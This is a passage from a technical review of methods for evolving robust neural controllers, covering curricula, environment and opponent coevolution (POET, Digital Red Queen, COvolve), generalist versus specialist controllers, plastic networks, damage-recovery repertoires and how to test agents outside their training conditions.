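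Milano and Nolfi point out that the time needed to estimate difficulty grows exponentially with the number of varied quantities. The pole task has 15,625 conditions. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a run contains at least a million episodes, with at least 100,000 in the first tenth of its generations. That is about six per condition, enough to fill each condition's record of five scores. With eight varied quantities, 100,000 episodes would reach fewer than a quarter of the conditions.

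For future work, they suggest training a neural network to predict a condition's difficulty from its settings. Results on a 10° slope could then inform the estimate for an 11° slope, and the method would no longer need to visit every condition. A coarse grid may also be enough in many cases. The pole-balancing agents evolved with only five values per quantity, but their test drew values from the whole continuous range.

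Scores also don't distinguish hard conditions from impossible ones, such as many of the starts in Nicolau and colleagues' single-pole study. A curriculum that favours low-scoring conditions would keep drawing impossible starts, which reveal little about which candidate is better. This could be why the fourth-power function, which draws more heavily from the hard end than the cubic one, did worse on the poles, but Milano and Nolfi did not test for impossible conditions. They also mention choosing conditions by how much progress agents are making in each, which would avoid the problem because agents make no progress in an impossible condition.

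### Schedules set in advance

An older approach, incremental evolution, fixes the order of the conditions before the run starts. Milano and Nolfi cite a 1994 experiment by Harvey, Husbands and Cliff in which agents evolved to track large immobile targets, then small immobile ones, then small moving ones. The experimenter must know which conditions are harder, which is difficult when conditions vary in several ways at once. For example, a steep floor with low friction may be harder or easier than a gentle slope with high friction.

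Gradual schedules do not always help. Carvalho and Nolfi tried two schedules for increasing the noise on their walking robots' motor commands. One increased the noise during each episode, so only robots that stayed up long enough met strong noise. The other increased it from generation to generation. They expected both schedules to help, but neither did better than constant noise over 10 replications. The three robots they tested could already evolve under strong constant noise, so a gradual start was unnecessary. A schedule might have made more difference to the humanoid, which they left out of this comparison.

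In 2011, Bongard, in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, found a clear benefit from a schedule that changed the robots' bodies. Simulated robots with four or six legs had to reach a light 20 m away, either straight ahead or up to 45° to the left. Evolution went through four phases, and each phase ended when a controller reached the light:

| Phase | The robot's body during an episode |
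|---|---|
| 1 | Starts legless, like an eel, and grows legs until it stands upright at the end |
| 2 | Grows in the same way, but stands upright after two-thirds of the episode |
| 3 | Stands upright after one-third of the episode |
| 4 | Stands upright on full-grown legs throughout |

Bongard ran 5,000 evolutionary runs, 100 for each combination of robot, schedule and position of the light. The four-phase schedule found a successful upright robot sooner than evolving upright robots from the beginning did, for the six-legged robot in all five positions and for the four-legged one in the hardest position. Bongard then reran each final controller 100 times with small random disturbances. The controllers whose ancestors had changing bodies lost less performance. Bongard suggests that these ancestors had to keep moving towards the light while the relation between their movements and their sensor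 readings changed, and that this also prepared the controllers for disturbances.

Results depended heavily on how the bodies changed. In another schedule, robots were legless in the first phase and had longer legs in each later phase, but no body changed during an episode. These runs took longer than runs with no change. Bongard's explanation is that a controller suddenly faces an unfamiliar body at the start of each phase, so the same movements produce different sensor readings and fitness collapses. In the successful schedule, controllers experienced the upright body in the first phase, and later phases only required them to use it for longer. A second set of runs supported this explanation, as schedules whose first phase included the adult body worked well, while one whose first phase was entirely legless did poorly.

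The successful schedules started with the whole range of bodies and narrowed it to the final one. This differs from the usual advice to start easy and add difficulty later, and the difference may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations* and similar work on ordered body shapes belong to the same line of research.

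Experiments with growing bodies have not always found greater robustness. *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers* (2020) compared robots whose legs grew until generation 60 of 300, robots whose joints gained a wider range of motion over the same period, and robots that did not develop. When the best controllers from 20 runs were tested on bodies with different leg lengths and ranges of motion, neither kind of development showed a clear advantage. The result may differ from Bongard's because these controllers evolved for another 240 generations with a fixed body, during which selection no longer rewarded tolerance of other bodies, whereas Bongard stopped each run as soon as an upright robot succeeded.

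### Starting in static environments

Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026), in *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, tested whether agents benefit from evolving in a stable environment first. The question came from biology, where large brains are associated with variable habitats. Agents searched a 10 × 10 grid for food and had to avoid poison, which they could recognise only by colour. In the changing environments, the colours changed with the seasons. Each season always had the same colours in the predictable version, while every change brought new colours in the unpredictable one. The agents' connection weights also changed during their lifetimes, so they could learn which colours to eat. Larger networks used more energy, which lowered fitness.

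One group evolved with four seasons from the beginning. A second group spent 200 generations with one season before switching suddenly to four, and a third moved from one season to four in steps of 100 generations. Each group had 20 runs of 1,100 generations. In the predictable version, the three groups collected about equal amounts of food. In the unpredictable version, both groups that started with one season did significantly better than the group that always had four. The sudden and gradual switches worked equally well.

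Conditions still varied in the static phase, because each agent's fitness was averaged over ten trials with different food colours. Agents with one season had to learn the colours once in each trial, while agents with four seasons had to keep relearning them. The result therefore supports starting with an easier version of the same skill, and is consistent with the finding that agents scored in one fixed situation usually fail elsewhere.

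Heesom-Green and colleagues attribute the advantage to larger networks. Before the switch, networks stayed about the same size in the static environment but shrank in the changing ones, where energy was harder to obtain. In the unpredictable version, the agents that started with one season still had larger networks at the end. Alternatively, learning once may have prepared the agents to relearn, whatever the size of their networks. Repeating the experiment with networks of fixed size would distinguish between these explanations. It would also show whether the result applies to most robot experiments, in which the designer fixes the size of the network and the network uses none of the agent's energy.

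### Evolving environments together with agents

A curriculum can also create its own conditions. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, introduced an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses together with neural networks that learn to cross them. It uses a two-legged walker like Milano and Nolfi's, and the courses vary in the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and one random network, then repeats three steps:

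1. **Create courses.** When a network scores at least 200 on its course, which usually means that it can reach the end, POET makes randomly altered copies of the course. It keeps a copy only if the score on it lies between 50 and 300, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy, and gives priority to unusual courses. It holds at most 20 courses and drops the oldest to make room.
2. **Improve networks.** An evolution strategy improves each network on its own course.
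3. **Transfer networks.** At intervals, POET tries the networks from the other courses on each course. If one of them does better than the network already there, it takes over.

Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved if the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. When they ran the evolution strategy from scratch on three of the courses that POET had solved, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles, because they lost 100 points for falling. Wang and colleagues also tried a direct schedule that started on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards a chosen course, with as much computation as POET had used to solve it. This schedule often solved the easiest of three classes of course but failed on the two harder ones.

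Transfers were essential to POET, which solved none of the courses in the hardest class without them. About half of the attempts to replace a network succeeded. In one run, the walker on the flat course moved on its knees, which was good enough there. A copy of it was moved to a course with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. Back on the flat course, this network walked faster and with less effort, and further evolution raised its score to 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of computation. The kneeling walker did not improve on its own even after 3,000 more iterations.

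These comparisons favour POET because the targets were courses that it had already generated and solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. An experimenter who needs a controller for a particular range of terrain may therefore get many solved courses but not the ones they need.

Milano and Nolfi raise the more basic objection that POET's solutions fit their own environments and do not necessarily work in others. The algorithm's design supports this, because selection only ever compares networks on one course at a time, even though transfers can give a network ancestors from several courses. POET also stores each course's random seed to reproduce the course exactly, so a network can adapt to the particular positions of that course's stumps and gaps. Wang and colleagues suggest that a later version could select for generality by combining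 several courses into one and adding up the scores. In its original form, POET is better at producing a graded set of difficult conditions than at producing one robust agent.

### Opponents as conditions

When the condition is an opponent, it can evolve too. This approach, called competitive coevolution, automatically produces opponents that exploit an agent's weaknesses. However, Milano and Nolfi note that it does not necessarily lead to steady progress. An agent may learn to beat its current opponent but lose the ability to beat an earlier one, so the population cycles through strategies instead of steadily improving.

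*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied evolution against opponents in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a simulated computer's memory of 8,000 cells and try to crash each other. A language model wrote the first programs and made the mutations. The search kept a grid of the best programs for different styles of play, so that one style could not take over too early.

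A program's fitness depended on how long it survived and how many others survived with it. In a battle between N programs, N points are spread evenly over the time steps, and the survivors at each step share that step's points. If two programs both last the whole battle, each gets 1 point. If one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Kumar and colleagues averaged each program's fitness over 20 battles with different starting positions, and counted the program with the higher average as the winner.

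In the first experiment, they evolved one program against each of 294 human-written programs. For 283 of these opponents (96.3%), at least one evolved program won or tied. On average, though, a single evolved program won or tied against only 27.9% of the opponents. The 27.9% figure measures robustness, since it shows how well one agent copes with unfamiliar opponents. Reaching 96.3% would require knowing which program to use against each opponent.

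In the second experiment, each of many rounds of evolution produced a new program that had to do well in a battle against the winners of earlier rounds, which no longer changed. Kumar and colleagues ran this from 96 different starting opponents and tested the winners in one-to-one battles against 317 human-written programs. The share of these programs that a winner beat or tied with, which they call its generality, rose over the rounds. One of the strong programs they present as examples beat 80.1% of the human-written programs and beat or tied with 84.5%, but a typical winner would probably do less well.

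Kumar and colleagues also varied how many earlier winners each new program had to face. Generality rose over the rounds even when each program faced only the most recent winner, which fits the evidence from pole balancing that a small set of conditions can be enough if it keeps changing. A longer history did reduce circular results, in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A history of ten winners produced 77% fewer of these than a history of one.

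Part of the rise in generality may come from additional search. A winner from a late round builds on the search of all earlier rounds, whereas each specialist in the first experiment had only one round of 1,000 iterations. Evolving specialists against a single opponent for the same total number of iterations would show how much the changing opponents contributed. There is some evidence that the opponents mattered, since winners from separate runs came to perform more alike against the human-written programs, although their code did not become more alike. Different runs appear to have found similar general strategies. Judging by the search grids, one of these is to start many parallel processes so that an opponent has to stop them all.

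### A mixture of policies

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) combines evolving environments with remembering earlier opponents. Language models write both the environments and the policies (the controllers) as Python programs, which compete in a game that rewards policies for succeeding and environments for making them fail. Sygkounas and colleagues argue that training a separate policy for each environment, as POET does, reduces robustness and lets policies forget earlier environments.

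In each iteration, the language model writes several variants of a policy, and the one that does best in the newest environment joins the collection. COvolve then measures the success rate mᵢⱼ of every policy i in every environment j over 100 episodes. From these it calculates a probability pᵢ for using each policy, chosen to make the worst result over all the environments as good as possible:

p* = arg max over p of [ min over j of Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢⱼ ].

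This mixture is the policy side of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Finally, the language model writes several new environments, and the one in which the mixture does worst joins the collection.

A small invented example shows what the mixture achieves:

| | Environment A | Environment B | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
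| Policy 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Policy 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Policy 1 with probability 0.385, otherwise policy 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The mixture has a much better worst case than either policy, but its average lies between theirs. No mixture can have a higher average than its best policy, because its score in each environment is a weighted average of its policies' scores. COvolve draws one policy at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, without looking at the environment first. In environment A, it therefore still uses policy 2 most of the time and usually fails when it does. The mixture makes failure equally likely in both environments, but it does not produce an agent that can handle both.

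Sygkounas and colleagues tested COvolve on mazes with locked doors, navigation between obstacles and simulated city driving. As the collection of environments grew, the newest policy did worse in the older ones, while the mixture of policies kept its performance. Asking the language model to write a policy directly for the hardest environment consistently failed, so the intermediate environments were useful. To prevent the environment side from winning with impossible tasks, they supplied functions that check whether each new environment can be solved.

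They then ran the final policies in standard environments that had played no part in the process. The table gives average scores over two runs, with 100 episodes per run:

| Test environment | Newest policy only | All policies equally often | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
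| Driving in an unfamiliar town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The perfect maze scores are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Sygkounas and colleagues state, the test environments were substantially simpler than the evolved ones. The standard mazes have at most one locked door and one key, while the evolved ones often require several keys and doors in sequence. The newest policy also scored 1.00 on all three mazes, so they cannot show any benefit from the mixture. The methods did score differently on the driving test, but the difference between 0.71 and 0.62 rests on two runs, across which the newest policy's score had a standard deviation of 0.09. The mazes show that the policies kept the basic skills that easier tasks require, but testing whether they generalise to new problems as hard as those they evolved on would require unfamiliar mazes with several keys and doors.

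## One general controller, several specialists, or learning during use

COvolve ends with a collection of policies and picks one at random for each episode. The collection would do better if the agent could tell which policy suited the condition. A single controller that handled every condition would make the collection unnecessary. A controller could also change itself during the episode. The best choice depends on how much the conditions conflict, what the agent can sense, and how long it has to adjust.

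### Splitting a range of bodies between controllers

Triebold and Yaman (2024), in *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, measured what a general controller gains and loses. They varied two properties of the simulated body in each of four tasks: the length and mass of the pole in CartPole, the length and width of the legs in Bipedal Walker, and the lengths of the upper and lower legs in Ant, a four-legged robot, and Walker2D, a two-legged one. The learning set (the bodies used during evolution) contained 1, 16, 25, 49 or 64 bodies, with 30 replications for each combination of task and set size. The controllers had one layer of 10 or 20 internal neurons and no input describing the body.

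The search ran xNES for up to 5,000 generations:

1. In each generation, test all candidates on one body, the next in a fixed order, and update the search distribution.
2. Test the candidate that did best on that body on every body in the learning set. Save it if its average is the highest so far.
3. If fitness stops improving for a set number of generations, remove the bodies on which the saved controller scores more than one standard deviation below its average.
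4. When the saved controller reaches a target score or the budget runs out, keep it and start again from scratch on the removed bodies.

The result is one controller if a single network is enough, and a small team if not. A looser limit of two or three standard deviations removed too few bodies to keep overall performance good. The table compares controllers evolved on one body with those evolved on 64. All of them were tested on the same wide set of bodies, many of which were never used in evolution.

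| Task | Score on the default body, 1 → 64 | Bodies handled well in the wide test set, 1 → 64 | Controllers needed for 64 bodies (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | best possible → best possible | 37% → 69% | 1 |
| Bipedal Walker | fell | rose | 2.5 |
| Ant | 1,482 → 562 | 14 → 112 | 2.3 |
| Walker2D | 2,420 → 843 | rose, but stayed below 30 | 3.1 |

The generalists handled more bodies in every task, but outside CartPole they lost much of their performance on the default body. The size of that loss is probably not typical, because the learning sets in Ant and Walker2D start from the default body and add only longer legs, which puts the default at a corner of the grid. Ant controllers evolved on 64 bodies scored a median of 1,998 on a test set around their learning set but 562 on the default body, so they evidently walked well on longer legs and badly on the shortest. Comparing generalists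 and specialists on a body in the middle of the grid would give a fairer estimate of the loss.

Testing only one agent on every body reduces a generation from k × n episodes to k + n, where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of bodies. For Bipedal Walker, with 23 candidates and 64 bodies, that is 87 episodes instead of 1,472. Triebold and Yaman's method did significantly better than ordinary xNES, which averaged every candidate's score over all 64 bodies, on both tasks they tried, CartPole and Bipedal Walker. On Bipedal Walker, their method completed 1,954 generations in about 170,000 episodes, while ordinary xNES completed only about 200 generations in about 290,000 episodes.

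This comparison covers only the two extremes, one body per candidate and all 64. In Pagliuca and Nolfi's pole experiments, xNES did far better with 50 episodes per candidate than with one or 1,000, so five or ten bodies per generation might beat both methods. On Bipedal Walker, the new method could also divide the bodies between controllers, while ordinary xNES had to find one controller for all of them. On CartPole, the new method never split the set, so its advantage there must come from scoring each candidate on one body. The one-body scheme still uses nearly three quarters of its episodes to test a single agent. Running that test every fifth generation would cut total episodes by more than half, but might miss a good controller that appears between tests.

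Going from one body to 64 raised the average number of generations by 68% for CartPole, 125% for Bipedal Walker, 92% for Ant and 48% for Walker2D. Evolving 64 separate specialists would take 64 times as many generations as evolving one. The advantage is smaller when measured in episodes, because each generation now includes the test on up to 64 bodies. For Bipedal Walker, the whole set takes about eight times as many episodes as a single body, or about an eighth as many as 64 specialists would need.

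The order of the bodies mattered too. On CartPole and Bipedal Walker, the best general controllers came from a regular order that raises one body measurement step by step, then moves the other to its next value and repeats. Drawing bodies at random did worse, and a random walk that moved five steps at a time did worst. Triebold and Yaman attribute the advantage of the regular order to the small differences between successive bodies. The advantage could also come from covering the bodies evenly, since the regular order includes every body once in 64 generations, while 64 random draws miss about 23 of them on average. Testing a shuffled order that still included each body once per cycle would separate the two explanations.

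### When breadth costs peak performance

In any single condition, the best possible specialist is at least as good as the best possible generalist, because a search for specialists could in principle also find the generalist. But the search rarely finds the best possible agent, so a generalist can beat the specialists that evolution produces. Whether one does depends on how well the search for specialists was going.

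Action noise improved Carvalho and Nolfi's walking robots, even in tests with hardly any noise, by helping populations that were stuck on standing still. Triebold and Yaman had set the reward for staying upright to zero in Ant and Walker2D, so their specialists did not get stuck that way. Variation did little to help the search there, and its drawback was visible. Variation may have the same drawback in CartPole, but it would not show because generalists and specialists both reach the maximum score.

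A generalist performs worse than a specialist partly because it splits the same computing budget across several bodies and so gets less practice on each. More computation would reduce this loss, but conflict between conditions is harder to remove. If a long-legged body needs a slow hip swing and a short-legged one needs a fast swing, a controller that cannot tell them apart must compromise.

An extreme case appears in de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*. They evolved simulated soft robots made of up to 25 blocks, which had to move right in one generation and left in the next. The floor was flat and the robots had no sensor for the required direction, so each robot moved in the same way whatever the goal, and its score for going left was exactly the negative of its score for going right:

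f(a, left) = −f(a, right).

Every possible agent averages zero over the two conditions, so scoring each candidate in both directions would give selection no basis for preferring one over another, however many episodes each ran. Rough ground that changed between generations caused no such conflict, because one way of walking suits most rough ground.

### Sensing the condition

A fixed controller can resolve a conflict if its inputs show which condition applies. Pagliuca and Nolfi give this as a reason to evolve neural networks in particular, because one network can produce several behaviours and select the appropriate one when its inputs encode the state of the environment.

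The soft robots also learned during their lives, over 50 trials each. De Bruin and colleagues compared offspring that inherited their parent's learned weights with offspring that inherited the weights the parent had started with. Without a direction sensor, inheriting learned weights was a disadvantage, because the offspring started out trained to go the wrong way. With one extra input giving the direction, inheriting them became an advantage. After a few generations, a single set of inherited weights worked for two opposite directions before the offspring had learned anything.

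Triebold and Yaman's controllers had no such input, so their results show how much performance a general controller loses when it is not told its body's measurements. Adding leg length as an input might considerably reduce the loss on the default body, since the simulator can supply the correct value. If damage changed a physical robot's leg length, though, the value would be wrong, and a network that relied on it could do worse than one without it.

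Selection does not favour using sensors when one memorised sequence of movements achieves the maximum score. In *Encouraging Reactivity to Create Robust Machines* (2013), Lehman and colleagues rewarded robots directly for responding to changes in their surroundings. Robots evolved this way to navigate mazes were more robust than robots scored over many trials without the reward. The method is attractive because it can work without many varied episodes, but it also rewards useless reactions, such as twitching whenever a faulty sensor flickers. Task fitness can remove robots that react this way only if the reactions harm performance in the episodes used during evolution.

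### Making different conditions alike

An agent can also cope with varying conditions by acting so that the differences between them disappear. Carvalho, Milano and Nolfi (2018) found this convergent strategy in their pole-balancing agents.

A simplified cart shows how this works. Take two episodes that start with the cart 1 m apart, and a controller that pushes the cart towards the middle so that its distance from the middle shrinks by 10% at every step. The gap between the two episodes shrinks at the same rate. After 50 steps it is

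1 m × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 m,

or half a centimetre. From then on, the two episodes are practically the same, and whatever the agent does well in one it does well in the other. An agent that lacks this pull towards the middle would need good responses to every position on the track.

Convergence removes differences in the starting state, but some conditions last for the whole episode. On a 15° slope, the motor must push uphill with about 3.9 newtons on average, out of a maximum of 10, to hold a 1 kg cart with poles of 0.5 and 0.05 kg still. On a level floor the average push must be zero, so the controller must adjust its push to the slope. The controllers that Milano and colleagues evolved can do this because they have a slope sensor.

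This distinction helps diagnose a weak generalist. Recording the agent's state during episodes from different starting positions shows whether its paths converge. If they do and it still performs poorly on steep floors, it probably needs a better sensor or more practice on slopes, and more varied starting positions would not help much.

### Evolving the rules by which weights change

Some conditions are impossible to sense directly and difficult to foresee, such as a broken leg. In Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolution set no connection weights at all. Every episode began with random weights, and each connection then changed at every time step by

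Δw = η(A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D),

where x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. Evolution set η, A, B, C and D separately for each connection. Rules that depend on the activity of the two connected neurons in this way are called Hebbian. With η = 0.1, A = 1 and the other three at zero, activities of 0.8 and 0.5 raise the weight by 0.04, while activities of 0.8 and −0.5 lower it by 0.04. The agent received no reward signal during the episode. For a four-legged robot with 12,288 connections, evolution had to find 61,440 numbers.

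Najarro and Risi evolved these rules, and ordinary fixed weights for comparison, on an intact robot and on one with a damaged right front leg. They then tested both on a robot with a damaged left front leg. The table gives the average distance travelled over 100 episodes:

| Body | Used in evolution? | Evolved rules | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
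| Left front leg damaged | no | 452 | 68 |

The plastic robot kept walking on the unfamiliar body while the fixed one hardly moved, but the fixed robot went 40 to 50% further on the familiar bodies. If the goal is the greatest average distance, the plastic robot is the better choice only when the unfamiliar damage makes up more than about 56% of use. If a robot that cannot move at all is a serious problem, the plastic robot is the better choice even when that damage is much less common.

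The figure of 452 is probably optimistic. Najarro and Risi report the best controllers on each body from a single evolutionary run, so they apparently chose the winner partly by its results on the unfamiliar body. They also note that those results varied widely, and suspect that reliable generalisation would need evolution on many kinds of damage. They did not test the natural alternative, a fixed network evolved on more kinds of damage. The experiment favours plasticity because evolution included only one damaged leg, and the condition left out was the mirror image of one the experimenter had already thought of.

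Plasticity did not always lower performance. In a car-racing game that generates a new track for each episode, the plastic network averaged a score of 872 over 100 tracks and the fixed one 711, even though the plastic network started each track with random weights.

### Learning, or a different way of walking?

A plastic network may do better on a damaged body because it learns about the damage, or because its changing weights produce movement that still works despite the damage. Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, tested this by switching plasticity off mid-episode. They used the same kind of rule, and divided all the weights in a layer by the largest one after each update to stop them from growing without limit.

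In a network that updated its weights at every step, the weights rose and fell in time with the robot's stride. When Dittrich and colleagues paused the updates, the simulated half-cheetah could no longer move, because the changing weights were part of the mechanism that produced its gait. A second version updated its weights less often and used neural activity averaged over several steps. Its weights settled soon after the start, and pausing the updates then had little effect. When this robot ran into a hanging 50 kg weight, which it had never encountered during evolution, its network weights changed briefly and returned to almost the same values, and the robot recovered its stride.

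Dittrich and colleagues conclude that in their setting evolution tuned weights and movement to work together and did not produce a mechanism for learning. Najarro and Risi's networks, by contrast, needed only 30 to 80 steps of plasticity to reach good weights, and kept performing well once those weights were frozen. Evolved rules can therefore produce either learning or a system that depends on weights and movement changing together, and telling the two apart requires freezing the weights.

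The damage test by Dittrich and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They evolved plastic networks on a four-legged robot that was either intact or had one shortened front shin, then tested them with a shortened rear shin. PPO, the reinforcement-learning baseline, was significantly better on the three familiar bodies, and the plastic networks were better on the two unfamiliar ones. But the PPO controller was also trained by a different method, with one billion steps of experience compared with six billion for the plastic networks. A fixed network evolved with the same algorithm as the plastic ones would have isolated the effect of plasticity. Both versions of the plastic network ended up with oscillating weights on this task and did about equally well.

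The tests on ordinary bodies did include a comparison between plastic and fixed-weight networks. With similar numbers of evolved parameters, the best plastic network scored 7,394 on the half-cheetah, while the best fixed-weight network, which had memory, scored 4,455. On the hopper there was no real difference, with 4,100 for the best plastic network and 4,186 for a fixed one. Plasticity can therefore improve performance in the conditions used in evolution, so a good score on an altered body is not by itself a sign of adaptation.

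Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, went further and damaged a physical robot, a gecko-like machine with 16 joints. Its plastic controller had evolved in simulation, on flat ground with an intact body. The robot walked at about 12 cm/s when intact, 5 cm/s with either the left front or the right hind leg locked in place, and 4 cm/s with both front legs locked. That is impressive for a controller that evolved without damage, but they did not run a fixed-weight controller on the same damaged bodies, so we don't know how much plasticity contributed.

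### Plasticity in familiar conditions

A rule that changes weights in unfamiliar conditions also changes them in familiar ones. Hammami and colleagues evolved a maze robot's controller in bright light, then added plasticity, which let the robot cope with dim light. When they tested the plastic version in bright light, the robot headed straight to the left and got stuck by a wall, because the strong light readings kept strengthening the same connections. The evolved controller without plasticity had completed this task.

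Hammami and colleagues had set the learning rate by hand, and it was too high for a condition that needed no change. In a second experiment, with extra obstacles in the corridors, they used a rate 133 times lower. The plastic robot then reached its goal in the original maze and with two or four obstacles, while the fixed one succeeded only in the original maze. Each result comes from one run per direction of turn. The method also multiplies the learning rate by the robot's current fitness, which includes its distance from the goal, so the robot would need to know that distance during use.

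Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, also used reward to change weights during the episode, while evolution chose the network's wiring. Their plastic networks beat ordinary NEAT, which keeps weights fixed during an episode, on three of four standard tasks in 30 runs each, and tied on CartPole, where both reached the maximum. They compared the best fitness reached and did not test altered bodies, so the result is more about search efficiency than robustness.

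The theoretical guarantee is also limited. It bounds regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best single choice of wiring and fixed weights in hindsight. Under the stated assumptions, regret grows no faster than √T over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. A plastic agent that met this bound would do about as well as the best fixed network in the long run, but not necessarily better. One assumption is that the plasticity rule already pushes the weights in a useful direction, which is what an experimenter would most like to have proved.

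### Searching a repertoire after damage

A robot can instead carry many behaviours and test them when something goes wrong. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm in simulation to build a large collection of different walking gaits, each good of its kind. Gaits that load the legs differently are likely to fail for different reasons, so some should still work after any particular injury. When a six-legged robot was damaged, it searched the collection by trial and error. It recovered from five kinds of injury in under two minutes, without working out what was broken.

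The search is quick because each trial also says something about gaits the robot has not tried. The method, Bayesian optimisation, keeps a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for every gait. De Bruin and colleagues, who use it for learning in their soft robots, choose the next trial by the highest value of

μ + 3σ,

which favours options that look good or are still uncertain. Imagine gaits A, B and C with predicted speeds of 30, 28 and 22 cm/s, where A and B both put most of the weight on the left front leg. That leg breaks, and A manages only 4 cm/s. The method lowers its prediction for B as well, because similar gaits tend to have similar speeds, and tries C next.

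Nisioti and colleagues found a related benefit of variety in a population that keeps evolving. In a task where each switch changed which actions led to the only reward, a genetic algorithm that rewarded varied behaviour found the new solution after 57% of switches, while the plain version did so after 11%. A network built by averaging the members' weights did not share this gain, because averaging networks that solve different tasks can produce one that solves none. For the same reason, an experimenter cannot merge specialists into a generalist by averaging their weights.

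A repertoire adds little work during use if nothing has changed, since the robot keeps its usual gait. After a change, the robot needs a way to measure its own performance, time for several poor attempts, and a body that survives them. A walking robot on a laboratory floor meets all three conditions, while a cart that drops its poles in the first second doesn't meet any of them.

### A rule for choosing

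Pagliuca and Nolfi note that robustness is the only option when conditions change too fast, when the agent cannot monitor them closely enough, or when adapting costs too much. That makes a single fixed controller the natural starting point. The following order of checks tries the cheaper options first:

1. Evolve one generalist, and evolve specialists for three or four conditions that include the middle and the edges of the range. If the generalist comes close to the specialists, use it.
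2. If it falls well short, look for a conflict between conditions. Add a sensor or memory that would let the agent tell them apart, then evolve the generalist again.
3. If the gap remains and the conditions are known in advance, use specialists, provided something can identify the condition reliably. Let s be a specialist's score in its own condition, b its score in the wrong one, and g the generalist's score. Specialists win on average if the right one is chosen with a probability above (g − b)/(s − b). With scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, that is two times in three.
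4. If the conditions cannot be listed in advance but last a long time, use a repertoire. With m failed trials at score b, it overtakes the generalist after m(s − b)/(s − g) episodes. Eight failed trials with the same scores take 24 episodes to pay back.
5. If an unforeseen change may come in the middle of an episode and leaves no room for failed trials, evolve plasticity. Include several kinds of change in evolution, compare the result with a fixed network evolved on the same conditions, and test it in familiar conditions as well as altered ones.

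## Performance in conditions outside those used in evolution

An agent that copes with every slope up to 15° may fail at 16°, because its evolution included no slopes that steep. Researchers often describe their test conditions as "unseen" or "novel", which can mean anything from a new random draw to a new physics engine, and an agent can do well on one such test and badly on another.

### Four grades of test

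Tests fall into four grades by how far their conditions differ from those used in evolution. The examples use the double-pole cart, with agents evolved on slopes of 0 to 15°.

| Grade | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same range | New values from the ranges used in evolution | A 7.3° slope that no episode happened to use |
| Just beyond | Values slightly outside a limit | A 17° slope |
| Far beyond | Values well outside a limit | A 30° slope |
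| Different kind | Something that evolution never varied | Longer poles, gusts of wind or another physics engine |

The line between the two middle grades is a matter of judgement. One workable convention is to count values up to 20% past a limit as just beyond it and values at twice the limit as far beyond it.

Much of the evidence on evolving robust agents comes from tests within the range of conditions used in evolution. The 1,000 random conditions in the double-pole studies came from the ranges used in evolution, and the racing drivers' test episodes began at new points on the same circuit. These tests expose agents that have adapted only to a small set of conditions, but they don't show how agents perform outside the range. A few studies did test agents outside it. Carvalho and Nolfi tested their walking robots with starting postures spread three times as widely as in evolution, Triebold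 and Yaman used a wide set of bodies as well as a near one, and Kumar and colleagues tested evolved programs against human-written opponents.

Conditions outside the range used in evolution are not always harder. For example, the unfamiliar mazes in Sygkounas and colleagues' work were simpler than those used in evolution.

### Measuring the score retained

A raw score in a new condition is hard to interpret, because it mixes the agent's failure to generalise with the difficulty of the condition. Two reference scores help to separate them. An untrained network gives the score that requires no ability, and an agent evolved in the new conditions with the same budget gives a rough idea of what is achievable there. If a is the agent's score in the new conditions, u the untrained network's and r the reference agent's, and a₀ and u₀ are the first two scores in the same-range test, then

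score retained = (a − u) / (a₀ − u₀),

share of the achievable score = (a − u) / (r − u).

These invented scores for the double-pole cart, on a scale from 0 to 1, show why both figures are useful:

| Test | Agent | Untrained network | Agent evolved there | Score retained | Share of the achievable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same range, 0 to 15° | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 100% | 100% |
| Just beyond, 15 to 18° | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 81% | 85% |
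| Far beyond, 30° | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 16% | 42% |
| Different kind, another physics engine | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 50% | 51% |

The score retained is by far the lowest on the 30° slope. But much of that drop comes from the slope itself, because the motor needs about 7.6 of its 10 newtons just to hold the cart still there, and even an agent evolved on the slope reaches only 0.30. In the other physics engine a score of 0.74 is possible, so nearly all of the drop there comes from the agent.

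A full test then takes four steps:

1. Before evolution starts, choose the conditions for each grade and set them aside for the final test.
2. Push each quantity past its limit on its own, then push several past their limits together.
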